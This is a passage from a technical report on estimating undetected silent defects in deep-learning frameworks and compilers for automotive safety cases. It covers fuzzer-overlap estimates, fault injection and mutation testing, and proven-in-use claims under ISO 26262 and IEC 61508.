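*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), a companion study of the same tasks by the same team, compared five capture–recapture estimators at various points during each task. As in the other study, the "true" total was the number of bugs that the workers had found by the end. The results look more encouraging. After a tenth of the reports, the median estimates were 29% to 40% too low, and by the halfway point they were within 5%, although the errors in individual tasks still had standard deviations of 13% to 35%. But these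 errors only show how well the estimators predicted what the same crowd would find if it continued. They leave out the bugs that nobody ever reported, which are the ones a safety argument depends on.

### Five fuzzers and 77 known compiler bugs

The torch.compile study provides a better test, because its benchmark consists of bugs that developers had already confirmed and fixed. Li and colleagues started with their 116 correctness bugs. They left out those without code to reproduce them or an identifiable fix, those they could not reproduce in a released version, those that needed special hardware, and one that was not in the compiler itself. This left 77. They then ran five fuzzers on PyTorch versions 2.0 to 2.7:

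| Fuzzer | How it produces tests | Bugs found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeuRI | Builds networks from rules it infers about valid operations | 12 |
| WhiteFox | Uses a language model to analyse the compiler's optimization code and write tests for it | 12 |
| DeepConstr | Uses a language model to extract the conditions for valid inputs | 6 |
| Opera | Reuses tests written for deep learning libraries | 4 |
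| NNSmith | Builds networks from predefined rules | 4 |

The matching was unusually reliable. A bug counted as found by a fuzzer if one of the fuzzer's tests failed on the version before the developers' fix and passed on the version after it. But two of the 77 bugs had the same cause, a wrong setting for the GCC compiler, and would be one bug under a stricter count.

The five lists contain 38 entries but only 26 different bugs, so 12 entries are repeats. These totals are enough for an estimate that uses all five lists. If every bug were equally easy to find and the fuzzers were independent, NeuRI would miss any given bug with probability 1 − 12/N, and likewise for the others. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all five miss it. The number of missed bugs must also equal N − 26, so

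N(1 − 12/N)²(1 − 6/N)(1 − 4/N)² = N − 26.

The solution is N ≈ 38. A supplier with only the five lists would have concluded that about 12 bugs remained, but 51 did. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 30 to 60 for the total, so chance is unlikely to explain the error.

An estimate from only the two strongest fuzzers, NeuRI and WhiteFox, depends on how many bugs they share. Li and colleagues write that no other tool found seven of the 12 bugs detected by NeuRI and WhiteFox, which seems to mean that each found 12 bugs, including seven that no other tool found. They add that every tool found some bugs that the others missed. At least 17 of the 26 bugs were therefore found by only one tool, seven each by NeuRI and WhiteFox and at least one by each of the other three tools. That leaves at most nine bugs found by more than one tool. Those nine must include NeuRI's other five bugs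 and WhiteFox's other five, so the two fuzzers share at least one bug and at most five.

| Bugs shared by NeuRI and WhiteFox | Chapman estimate of the total |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 84 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 41 |
| 4 | 33 |
| 5 | 27 |

If two independent fuzzers each found 12 of 77 equally easy bugs, they would share 1.9 on average. The estimated total would be 168 with no shared bugs, 84 with one and 55 with two. The last two estimates are reasonably close to 77, but a method whose estimate changes by about 28 when a single bug appears on a second list is too unstable for a safety argument.

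Chao's formula is also sensitive to the exact overlaps. The lowest estimate consistent with the published totals is about 40 (26 + 0.8 × 17²/16), with 17 bugs on one list and eight on two. If the repeats were concentrated in fewer bugs, each on three or more lists, the estimate could exceed 77.

### Why the five-list estimate was too low

The fuzzers' success varied greatly with the type of bug:

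| Type of bug | In the benchmark | Found by at least one fuzzer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator-related (wrong translation of an operation such as a convolution) | 33 | 17 |
| Memory-related (wrong handling of data in memory) | 22 | 6 |
| Graph-related (wrong extraction or reuse of the network's graph) | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

None of the five fuzzers found any of the 15 graph-related bugs. Eleven of these bugs involved code that the fuzzers rarely generate, such as ordinary Python logic that controls which operations run. The other four needed a different oracle. Most compiler fuzzers use differential testing with a single run of the compiled model, but some graph bugs appear only on later runs. In one example from the study, a model returns the next number from a stored list each time it runs. The compiled version correctly returned 2, 3, 4 and 5, but then returned 5 twice more instead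 of 6 and 7 because it had reused an outdated graph.

Removing the 15 graph bugs from the benchmark would not change any of the five lists, so the estimate would still be 38. It would also be 38 if there were 1,000 such bugs, because capture–recapture cannot detect bugs that every tool is certain to miss, however many tools there are. Li and colleagues found 23 new bugs in current versions with their own test generator, and three of them were graph-related.

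The graph bugs account for only part of the error. Without them, the true total would be 62, and the fuzzers would still have missed 36 bugs instead of the estimated 12. For 13 of the 16 missed operator bugs, at least one fuzzer had covered the operation but not the extreme value or unusual setting that triggered the bug. Most of the missed memory bugs involved familiar operations in unusual combinations. The fuzzers could have found these bugs, but with a much lower probability than the bugs they did find. As in the example with easy and hard bugs, this makes the estimate too low.

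The fuzzers also specialised to some extent, which pushes the estimate up. NeuRI found three bugs involving operations that change data in place, and WhiteFox found none. Only WhiteFox found the three bugs that required a particular sequence of operations, probably because it analyses the optimization code. In the five-list estimate, the differences in difficulty evidently outweighed this effect.

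A supplier estimating how many new bugs remain would also have no patches to match reports with, because developers have not yet fixed those bugs. Li and colleagues left out everything the fuzzers found beyond the 77 for this reason. The supplier would have to inspect its reports to decide which were duplicates, and merging different bugs or counting the same bug twice would distort the estimate.

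### Three fuzzers and 257 known library bugs

An earlier study, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang, 2023), collected 627 bugs reported in PyTorch and TensorFlow between 2020 and 2022. It tested three fuzzers that call one library function at a time. FreeFuzz varies the inputs at random, DeepRel extends it by passing one function's inputs to similar functions, and DocTer takes its rules for valid inputs from the documentation. For 257 of the bugs, at least one fuzzer had the faulty function in its database. The fuzzers missed 235 of these, so their lists of detected bugs were very short.

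| Library | FreeFuzz | DeepRel | DocTer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| TensorFlow | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The six numbers add up to 22, which is also the total number of bugs that Shiri Harzevili and colleagues report as detected. It may be that no two fuzzers found the same bug, or the researchers may have added up the six numbers without removing duplicates. They tested each bug in only one release, so their results for each release limit how many duplicates there could be. In PyTorch, FreeFuzz and DeepRel both found bugs in just one release, seven and four respectively, so they could share at most four. In TensorFlow, only DeepRel and DocTer could share a bug, and at most one. The number of different bugs is therefore between 17 and 22.

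FreeFuzz and DeepRel produced lists of eight and seven PyTorch bugs. With no overlap between the lists, the Chapman estimate of the total is 9 × 8 − 1 = 71, the highest the formula can produce for lists of these sizes. The benchmark contained 176 PyTorch bugs in functions that both tools could test. With four duplicates, the estimate would fall to 13, and the supplier would expect about two more bugs when 165 remained.

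If two independent searches found eight and seven of 176 bugs that were equally easy to find, they would have no bugs in common about 72% of the time. A lack of overlap between such short lists is therefore unsurprising, and it can rule out small totals but cannot distinguish 176 bugs from 1,000. If there were 26 bugs or fewer, the chance of no overlap would be below 5%, so a supplier that trusted these assumptions could claim with 95% confidence that there were at least 27.

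The data on silent defects are even sparser. FreeFuzz and DeepRel each found only two bugs that gave inconsistent results, and DocTer, which looks only for crashes, found none. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues attribute 43 of the bugs that FreeFuzz and DeepRel missed to the fuzzers' inability to recognise inconsistent results. The researchers matched bugs by comparing error logs and stack traces, which works for crashes but would often fail for silent bugs.

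### When a small overlap is a warning

A small overlap is evidence against a claim that few bugs remain, provided both fuzzers find enough bugs and search for the same kinds. Suppose a supplier claims that its compiler has at most 40 silent bugs of a certain kind, and two fuzzers find 20 and 15 of them, with only three in common. If the total were 40, the fuzzers should share about 7.5 bugs, and the chance of sharing three or fewer would be below 1%. An assessor should therefore reject the claim unless the supplier can show that the fuzzers specialised in different bugs. Even then, it would be hard to argue that the search was complete, because the second fuzzer found 12 bugs that the first had missed.

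A large overlap is much weaker evidence that few bugs remain. In another experiment, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues gave all three fuzzers the same additional generator, which inserted extreme inputs such as very large integers. FreeFuzz and DeepRel then found the same 12 new bugs, and DocTer found 14, including nine of those 12. For the new bugs, Chapman's formula gives a total of exactly 12 for FreeFuzz and DeepRel, which would leave none to find, and 18.5 for FreeFuzz and DocTer, which had already found 17 between them. But at least 218 of the 257 bugs remained undetected. The fuzzers found many of the same bugs because they used the same list of extreme values, some of which the researchers had taken from the benchmark's own bugs.

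Fuzzers can share such a limitation by accident. Two teams may both start from the same public test suite, generate networks of similar size, or compare compiled with uncompiled results. A supplier that uses an overlap in its argument should therefore list what the tools have in common and report separate counts for each type of bug. In the torch.compile benchmark, no tool found a graph-related bug, but the overall figure of 38 did not show this. A separate count for that type would have been zero for every tool, whether the supplier had run three or five, leaving no basis for an estimate.

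The overlap between fuzzers can at best support a minimum for the total number of bugs. A maximum requires knowing what share of all bugs the fuzzers detect, which can be measured only on known bugs. The five fuzzers together detected 34% of the 77 bugs in the torch.compile benchmark. Even with an accurate total, the supplier would still have to work out how often its project triggers those bugs and with what effect.

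## Injecting faults to measure how many go unnoticed

In fault injection, a supplier inserts faults on purpose and records what happens, to measure what share of them its checks detect. The supplier knows where every inserted fault is, so it can count the ones its checks miss, which it cannot do with natural defects that nobody has found. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small inserted fault. A test that detects the fault "kills" the mutant, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score.

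### Four kinds of experiment with similar names

Researchers use the terms "fault injection" and "mutation" for at least four kinds of experiment, and only one puts the fault where a silent tool defect would be. In that experiment, a team changes the source code of the framework or compiler, for instance by turning a plus into a minus in a routine that computes gradients. The team then runs the project's own training code, unchanged, on the faulty tool.

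*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) changes the training program or the training data instead. Its mutation operators (rules for inserting one type of fault) are based on faults that developers have made. There are 24 operators, drawn from 793 real faults according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024). They include mislabelling some of the data, lowering the learning rate and removing an activation function. The supplier's own engineers might make these mistakes, and a correct framework would carry them out as written. They are relevant to tool defects only where the symptoms match, for example when a framework ignores a change to the learning rate.

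A third group of operators alters a model after training, by shuffling weights or blocking a neuron's output. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, offer eight of these alongside eight that change the data or the training program. Altering a trained model is fast because it requires no retraining. But Ma and colleagues designed their operators to judge the quality of test data, and write that these post-training operators do not directly simulate human faults. A team can use the altered models to try out its checks, but the damage may look nothing like what a faulty tool would cause.

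Simulated hardware errors are the fourth kind. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compares eight tools that inject faults at the framework level. They mostly flip bits or alter tensors, the arrays of numbers that a network processes, and none covers faults in the framework's code. A random bit flip is also a poor model of a systematic defect, which recurs in every run. A team could still use the technique to reproduce the effect of the repeated summation in Amazon's tests, without editing the framework, by multiplying certain gradients by eight at every step.

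"Model mutation" in framework testing means altering a neural network to create a new test input for a framework, as the tool described in *COMET* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2022) does. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 39 framework defects found with this approach and improvements to it. Model mutation is a form of fuzzing and injects no faults, so it finds natural defects but does not measure how many a project's checks would miss.

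### Error seeding

Error seeding uses planted faults to estimate the number of natural ones. Suppose a team plants 100 faults in a program, and testers who do not know where they are find 60 of them, along with 15 natural faults. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found 60% of those too. The estimated total is then

15 / 0.6 = 25,

so ten natural faults are left. This is capture–recapture with the planted faults as the marked animals. Chance alone could easily make the number left five or 15.

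The error is larger if the planted faults are easier to find than the natural ones. If the testers find natural faults at only half the rate of planted ones, there are 50 natural faults in total, and 35 are left. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, warn that engineers who plant bugs have their own ideas about which bugs are possible and where they occur. Automatic tools have a similar bias because each can insert only certain types of bug.

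Error seeding is awkward for silent defects because a supplier's testers may find no natural ones. The formula then gives an estimate of zero, whether the testers found 60 of the planted faults or six. The supplier can still calculate an upper bound. If each natural fault had a 60% chance of discovery and four existed, the testers would miss all four with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The supplier could therefore claim with 95% confidence that at most three exist. If natural faults were subtler and each had only a 5% chance of discovery, the bound would rise to 58.

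### A protocol for a training toolchain

The supplier can measure the effect and escape probabilities by injecting realistic faults, without needing any natural ones. Bug fixes are the best source. Each fix records a faulty version and a corrected one, so an engineer can put the bug back by reversing the fix. The 77 compiler bugs in the benchmark by Li and colleagues would be a good start for torch.compile. Some of those fixes will not reverse cleanly because the surrounding code has changed, so an engineer will have to write equivalent faults by hand. The set should also include faults in the libraries below the framework and in the converter that prepares the network for the car.

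Past fixes include only bugs that someone noticed, so an escape probability measured on them will probably be too low. Gopinath and colleagues warn of bias in bugs harvested from existing programs. The supplier can add mechanically generated mutants, which are not selected this way, and report the two groups separately. It should also run the framework's own tests on every faulty version and discard any version that fails, since the developers would probably have caught that fault before release.

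The supplier then inserts the faults one at a time, each into a clean installation so that old compiled code cannot hide the change, and retrains or recompiles the network with the same data and settings. This may take minutes for a compiler fault, but a fault that affects training requires a new training run. If each run takes two days, testing 200 faults takes 400 machine-days, or 2,000 with five runs per fault. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) reports that DeepCrime needed more than 123 hours for one small digit-recognition network. Most suppliers would have to use a smaller network or shorter training and argue that the results carry over to the full network and training run.

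The supplier next compares the faulty runs with normal variation between clean runs. *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?* (Jia, Zhong and colleagues) cites an experiment in which identical training runs differed in accuracy by around 10%. The supplier therefore needs several clean runs to measure how much its own network varies. If accuracy has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, comparing five clean runs with five faulty ones will detect a true difference of one point about 80% of the time, and will usually miss smaller differences. The supplier should decide in advance how large a change would matter for safety, then do enough runs to detect it.

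Finally, the project runs its usual checks on the altered networks, which should be mixed with some clean ones. Its engineers should set the alarm limits beforehand and should not know which networks are faulty. An alarm counts as a detection only if the clean network does not trigger it too.

### The escape probability from 200 faults

Suppose the lane-detection supplier injects 200 faults, 130 of them alter the network by more than its limit, and the checks miss 30 of those 130. The estimated escape probability is

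30 / 130 ≈ 23%.

The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 17% to 31% at 95% confidence. The supplier should use the upper end in a safety argument. Even if the checks had caught all 130 faults, the 3/n rule would still give an upper bound of 2.3%. To support an escape probability of one in 1,000, the supplier would need about 3,000 harmful faults with no misses.

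The effect probability is 130/200, or 65%, only if the project activated all 200 faults. Suppose the supplier's logs show that 40 faults never produced a wrong value, because the network did not use the faulty operation or used it only with inputs it handled correctly. The effect probability is then 130/160, or 81%, and the escape probability stays the same.

The interval also assumes that the 130 results are independent. Suppose they came from five variants of each of 26 faulty routines, and the checks caught either all five variants of a routine or none. The supplier would then have only 26 independent results, six of them misses, and the interval would widen to between 11% and 42%.

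The choice of faults can matter more than their number. Suppose 90 of the 130 faults were gross and the checks missed two of them, while 40 were subtle and the checks missed 28. If 80% of the harmful defects in released frameworks are subtle, the escape probability for real defects is

0.2 × 2/90 + 0.8 × 28/40 ≈ 56%.

This is far above the upper end of the original interval, which accounts only for sampling error among faults of the kind injected.

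### Faults injected into Theano, TensorFlow and Keras

In the largest experiment of this kind on frameworks, Jia and colleagues took three versions of a program that trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The versions were built on Theano (an older framework), TensorFlow and Keras. The researchers used a general Python mutation tool to create 1,832 faulty versions of the programs and the libraries beneath them. The tool swapped arithmetic operators, reversed comparisons, exchanged "true" and "false" or added one to a number, always in a line that training executed.

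| Library | Faulty versions | Ran without an error | Crashed | Hung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theano | 517 | 297 (57%) | 217 | 3 |
| TensorFlow | 461 | 266 (58%) | 195 | 0 |
| Keras | 854 | 538 (63%) | 315 | 1 |

About 60% of the faults were therefore silent, and most of those changed the network's accuracy by too little to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues, however, had avoided this sort of mutation in training programs because they thought even a slight change would often crash the program or produce an obvious anomaly.

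On these figures, the effect probability would be below a half. A supplier should not adopt that number, because a difference can be too small for a significance test to detect and still matter in a car, as Jia and colleagues point out. Overall accuracy on film reviews also cannot show whether a fault damages a rare but important class of inputs. Jia and colleagues trained on a single CPU thread to get repeatable results, which leaves out faults in GPU code and in communication between GPUs. In their results, faults in building or training the network had more visible effects than faults in preparing the data, so a supplier should expect its checks to have more trouble detecting defects in image preparation.

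In *The Unit Test Quality of Deep Learning Libraries*, Jia, Zhong and Huang again inserted faults into Theano, TensorFlow and Keras, but ran the libraries' own tests instead of training a network. The tests detected between 63% and 66% of the mutants in the files they were written for. In files they reached only indirectly, the tests missed more than half of the mutants.

The detection rate for silent faults is lower, because more than 60% of the detections came from a crash or hang rather than from a test that compared a result with its expected value. Of every 100 mutants, about 36 survived and 64 were detected, at most 26 of them by such a comparison. The comparisons therefore caught at most about 42% (26 of 62) of the mutants that did not crash or hang. Some survivors were harmless, such as those that only removed an alternative name for a function, so the detection rate for harmful silent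 faults may be somewhat higher.

The tests were also better at catching wrong logic than wrong values. Across the three libraries, they killed 81% of the mutants that changed a logical operator but only 34% of those that swapped "true" and "false". If natural faults follow the same pattern, the defects that remain in a released framework will more often be wrong values than wrong logic. All the mutants were in Python code, but TensorFlow's core is in C++, where Jia and colleagues expected faults to be harder for Python tests to detect.

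Code that no test runs greatly lowers the overall mutation score. *Automatic Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries* (2021) reports that the existing tests of five machine learning libraries ran only 34.1% of the code and had an average mutation score of 21.3%. If the mutants were spread evenly across the code, the tests killed about 62% of those in the code they ran, close to the rate for the three deep learning libraries.

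No one seems to have published an experiment that plants faults in torch.compile or in GPU code and measures how many a project's checks miss, so a supplier that wants this figure will have to run the experiment itself.

### Injected and real bugs in the torchtest2 evaluation

The evaluation of torchtest2, which inspects a PyTorch model before training, has the most careful design of the available experiments. It used 17 types of silent bug, such as a layer that the model never calls, an optimizer that lacks the last layer's weights, or an attention mask (which tells a model what to skip) that has no effect. The bugs were in models and training setups, so the results do not measure detection of framework defects, although the design would work for those too.

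Grzegorz Gwardys, who wrote the tool, first tuned it on 103 models. He then froze it and injected bugs into 191 models from families not used in the tuning, which gave 2,561 mutants. A mutant counted as detected only if the tool reported a failure on it and none on the same model without the bug. As a further control, some mutants contained a change with no effect, and the tool flagged none of them.

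| Check | Injected bugs detected | Healthy models with a false or unrelated alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Monitoring 100 training steps | 48% | 13% |
| An older tool, torchtest | 40% | 24% |
| Training on a single batch until the loss falls | 22% | 0% |
| One training step without an error | 0% | 0% |

Without the comparison with healthy models, the older tool would have scored 64% instead of 40%, because many of its alarms were unrelated to the injected bug. Gwardys calculated a 95% interval of 75% to 80% for torchtest2 by resampling whole models, since bugs in the same model are not independent trials. The interval does not account for the choice of the 17 bug types, and detection varied widely between them. On the original 103 models, the tool reported a failure for every model that wrongly used batch statistics after training, but for only 3% of those that left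 on dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. It gave a warning for most of the other models with dropout left on.

The tool detected 78% of the injected bugs but only about a fifth of the real silent ones. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch bug reports from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Only nine were silent bugs, and the tool could detect three of them. It also flagged two of the 18 published silent training errors mentioned earlier and might be able to detect a third, which brings the total to five or six out of 27. Most of the real bugs were in training loops, data handling, communication between GPUs or the framework, where inspecting the model cannot reveal them. An escape probability of 22% would therefore be too low by a factor of more than three for silent bugs in general.

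### The coupling effect

Supporters of mutation analysis argue that small artificial faults are still informative. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) traces their argument to a 1978 paper by DeMillo and colleagues. The first claim is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so most faults are small departures from a correct program. The second, called the coupling effect, is that complex faults are combinations of simple ones, so tests sensitive enough to detect all the simple faults will detect nearly all the complex ones too. If both claims hold, checks that kill most mutants will catch most real faults, and the surviving mutants show what kinds of real fault could remain. Gopinath and colleagues therefore list residual risk among the problems in fuzzing that mutation analysis could help to solve.

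There is good evidence from ordinary software that tests that detect injected faults also detect real ones. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study of several Java projects in which test suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults, and another at Google in which tests written to kill mutants also detected real bugs.

However, a mutation score that correlates with the detection rate for real faults may still be a poor estimate of that rate. If one set of checks kills 60% of mutants and detects 20% of real faults, and another kills 80% and detects 30%, ranking the sets by mutation score gives the correct order, but the scores are far higher than the detection rates, which a safety argument needs. Some surviving mutants also behave exactly like the original program, though the protocol excludes these by counting only faults that alter the network.

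Deep learning raises a further doubt because a training algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces the neural network. For this reason, *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning* questions whether the usual techniques match the classical idea. The assumption about competent programmers has no obvious meaning when a team alters the weights of a trained network. It does apply to a framework, which people write. But the supplier checks a network trained with the faulty framework, and training may compensate for a small error or amplify it. Nobody has shown that the coupling effect still holds after training.

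### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Ahmed and colleagues made the first direct comparison between mutants and real faults in deep learning. They took faulty training programs and their corrected versions from four public collections, created mutants of the corrected versions, and trained every version several times. They then checked whether the test inputs that exposed a mutant also exposed the real fault. Mutants made before training, as in DeepCrime, resembled the real faults significantly more than mutants made by altering a trained network. However, altering a trained network is much faster, taking about 1/150 of the time according to one study they cite.

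Ahmed and Makedonski later measured how strong the resemblance is for mutants made before training. For each test input, they estimated the probability that a fault makes the network get a previously correct answer wrong. They did this for the mutant and for the real fault, added up the smaller of the two probabilities over all inputs, and divided by the sum of the larger ones. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with nothing in common score 0. Suppose a mutant spoils one image with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, while the real fault does the reverse. The score is

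(0.2 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.25,

although both faults do the same total damage.

Across 62 real faults, the median score for most operators was between about 0.15 and 0.30. Some mutants scored above 0.6, but no operator produced them reliably, and mutants that were hard to detect were not consistently more realistic. Ahmed and Makedonski also applied the best-performing operator settings to another set of faults, which cut the number of mutants by 55.6% but hardly changed their typical realism. A typical mutant therefore harms different inputs from the real fault, which matters if a supplier's tests cover daylight well but wet roads at night poorly.

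These comparisons concern mistakes in training programs, so they are only indirect evidence about frameworks. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), who assembled one of the four collections for *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, deliberately left out framework bugs. They could reproduce only about 5% of the GitHub bugs they reviewed, which helps explain why researchers rely on artificial faults.

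Nobody seems to have measured how closely mutants resemble real silent numerical defects in frameworks and compilers. Some real defects look like simple mutants. Deleting one line could produce the missing communication step in Megatron-LM or the untransposed matrix of a faulty conversion routine. But many compiler bugs appear only under specific conditions, like those in the torch.compile benchmark that needed an extreme value or unusual setting. Changing a plus to a minus usually gives a wrong result whenever the line runs, so the checks have many more chances to detect it. Mechanical mutants are therefore likely to make a project's checks look better than they are, and reversed fixes should carry more weight in the estimate.

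Jia and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. Many of their 1,101 silent mutants did not observably change the trained network, and studies of real bugs leave out such bugs because they are hard to detect. A supplier that injects only past bugs may therefore overestimate the effect probability and underestimate the escape probability.

### Why the trigger probability remains unknown

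In the worked example, 30 of the 160 activated faults (about 19%) altered the network and escaped the checks. This estimates the product of the effect and escape probabilities. The chance of a corrupted release would be about 9% if the trigger probability were a half, and about 0.02% if it were one in 1,000. Both figures are compatible with the experiment, because the supplier decided how many faults to plant and would have obtained the same results whether the framework had no silent defects of its own or 50.

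The record of which planted faults the project activated does not fill this gap. It shows that the project would activate about 80% of such faults if the framework contained them, but not whether the framework contains any. Error seeding provides information about natural faults only through the ones that testers find. To estimate the trigger probability, the supplier needs evidence from uses of the real tool, with whatever defects it has.

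## Judging a claim that a framework is proven in use

PyTorch and TensorFlow have been in use for years, and a supplier may want to argue that they are "proven in use", meaning that their record of past operation is sufficient evidence of reliability. Safety standards accept such claims, but the conditions differ between components, which end up in the car, and tools, which do not.

### What the standards ask for

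| Standard | Applies to | Record it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262-8, Clause 14 | Components in the car | 12 million hours without a failure, to claim a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| ISO 26262-8, Clause 11 | Tools | Earlier use for the same purpose in comparable use cases |
| IEC 61508-7, Annex D | Existing software in general | 30 or 46 million hours without a failure, for the same claim |
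| EN 50129 (2003 edition) | Railway signalling | For the two highest safety levels, a million hours and at least two years with different equipment |

Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains where the first and third rows get their hours. The formula in Clause 14 is

required hours = MTTF × χ²/2.

MTTF is the mean time to failure that the manufacturer wants to demonstrate. The value of χ² comes from a standard table and depends on the confidence level and the number of failures seen. With no failures, χ²/2 is 1.2 at 70% confidence, 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%, and the last two are the numerators of the zero-failure bound used earlier. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, uses 95% or 99%. ISO 26262 requires only 70%, so a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass 30% of the time.

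A trained network can be a component in this sense. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, call proven in use the cheapest and easiest of five ways to fit such a network into the safety standards. However, the software binary and the processor must stay exactly the same, the record must cover a long period, such as a year, and nobody may retrain the network. The lane-detection supplier's previous network might meet these conditions, but its record would still be weak evidence about the framework. Every car in the fleet runs the same network, so the fleet's mileage, however large, tests only one use of the training tool.

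Clause 11 covers the framework itself. "Increased confidence from use" is one of its four methods for qualifying a tool, and Analog Devices notes that the choice among them depends on the tool confidence level (TCL) and the ASIL. According to Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, the standard highly recommends validating a TCL3 tool at ASIL D or developing it to a safety standard instead. A supplier that quotes 12 million hours for PyTorch is applying a test meant for car parts and, at TCL3 and ASIL D, is also using a method that the standard does not favour.

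The supplier could appeal to Annex D of IEC 61508-7 instead, which calls its statistical approach "particularly appropriate" for compilers and library modules. In a 2016 talk on his work with Littlewood, Ladkin called that sentence "woefully misleading" and complained that the annex had not changed since 1997. A later specification on reusing existing software (IEC, 2016) allows proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2, the lowest two of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

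The railway figure of a million hours is much easier to reach: 57 units running continuously for two years would be enough. Schäbe and Braband, who quote the guidance, note that the figure comes without an explanation. If none of those units failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 30 times the limit for SIL 3. The guidance also calls for a safety analysis and detailed documentation of even minor changes, so the hours were evidently not meant to suffice alone.

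### Schäbe and Braband's conditions

All these figures add up the hours of many separate units. Analog Devices asks whether 1,000 items running for 1,000 hours each are equivalent to one item running for a million hours. They are if failures form a Poisson process with the same constant rate for every item, and Schäbe and Braband explain when that assumption is fair.

Proven-in-use claims require rare, independent faults and an unchanging environment. These conditions come from a theorem by Grigelionis about combining many streams of events, which here are the failures caused by each fault. Even if the individual streams are irregular, the combined stream is close to a Poisson process unless one fault dominates, faults trigger each other, or the conditions that trigger them change over time.

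Schäbe and Braband set out practical requirements for a proven-in-use claim. The environment must trigger faults at random and be typical of the planned use. The units must be similar, so a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix. Every failure must be observable and recorded. The records must also show how long each unit was in use and when it was out of service.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, illustrates the first requirement. Using rough assumptions, Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without an incident before the first overdose, a sixth of the hours required by IEC 61508 for SIL 1. One of the faults occurred only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, which took practice. Operators therefore triggered it more often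 as they gained experience, so the machines' early record was a poor guide to later use.

Frameworks can also violate the requirement that failures be rare for every user. Suppose 1,000 teams each train ten networks, and a defect spoils every network trained by the five teams that use a certain layer. The failure rate across all the teams is 0.5%, but that figure is wrong for any new team, because its rate will be 100% if it uses the layer and zero if it doesn't.

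### The case for PyTorch and TensorFlow

The scale of use is the best argument for these frameworks. A single cluster of 50,000 GPUs adds 1.2 million GPU-hours a day, more than the railway guidance specifies for two years. The users are also varied. Analog Devices suggests that a safety case should mention when ten different applications have used a product, because ten teams have then validated it and exposed it to more combinations of inputs. Far more than ten applications have used PyTorch.

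PyTorch users report silent defects, and the maintainers treat them as critical. Anyone can read the reports on the project's tracker, which is rarely possible with a commercial tool.

The alternatives may also be worse. In the same talk, Ladkin asked the audience to imagine riding in a mine lift with software-controlled safety systems. In one version, the software has run for 15 years without a failure. In the other, engineers have rewritten it because its documentation did not meet the standard. The new documentation is perfect, but this is the new software's first trip. Most passengers would presumably prefer the old software. A supplier that replaced PyTorch with its own new framework would be in the same position as the engineers who rewrote the lift software.

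This is a good reason to choose a widely used framework, but it only ranks the options. To get a probability from a framework's history, the supplier has to work out how much of that history applies to its own project. The worked example in ISO (2012), a guideline to the first edition of ISO 26262, defines the candidate and analyses the changes to it before considering target values, and a framework's history needs to be assessed in the same order.

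### Is it the same version?

PyTorch went from version 2.0 in March 2023 to version 2.7 in the spring of 2025, or one feature release about every three and a half months. A record that covers "PyTorch" for several years therefore covers many different programs. Fast repair improves the tool but weakens the argument further, because each fix replaces the version whose record was accumulating.

In *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, Ladkin (2013) describes a fictional temperature sensor. Version 1.4 of its software has run for half a million hours in 100 installations without a failure, more than the 460,000 hours that SIL 1 requires at 99% confidence. The sensor then fails about once every two weeks in a new customer's plant. The maker fixes the fault and releases version 1.5, but it cannot count the old hours toward the new version because the sensor with version 1.4 was, in Ladkin's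 words, "disproven in use". After another year and half a million more hours, version 1.5 has enough history for SIL 1. A customer that needs SIL 2 would have to wait until the record reached 3 million hours.

Part of an old record can sometimes still be used after a change. The fault in the story was in the event-logging software, so the maker separated it from the software that processes measurements and showed that the two did not interfere. It then relied on specifications and formal proofs for the unchanged part. The lane-detection supplier could likewise compare two PyTorch releases and show that the code its network runs is the same in both. The comparison would have to include the numerical libraries and communication software, since 27 of the 61 problems in Amazon's tests came from a framework's dependencies. This may be manageable for a few long-established operations, but it is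 much less promising for torch.compile, which developers are still changing quickly.

### Is the configuration comparable?

The sensor failed because the new plant used it differently. In the old plants, extreme heat and caustic air occurred only when something went wrong. The operators then shut the plant down, and the restart cleared the software's memory. The new plant reached those conditions for a few hours every day, with no shutdown. The sensor's new supporting chips, which the maker had carefully checked, raised more error signals in the heat. After several bursts of these signals, the log overflowed. The conditions were within the sensor's specification, and an assessor had accepted them as "sufficiently similar", the wording in IEC 61508.

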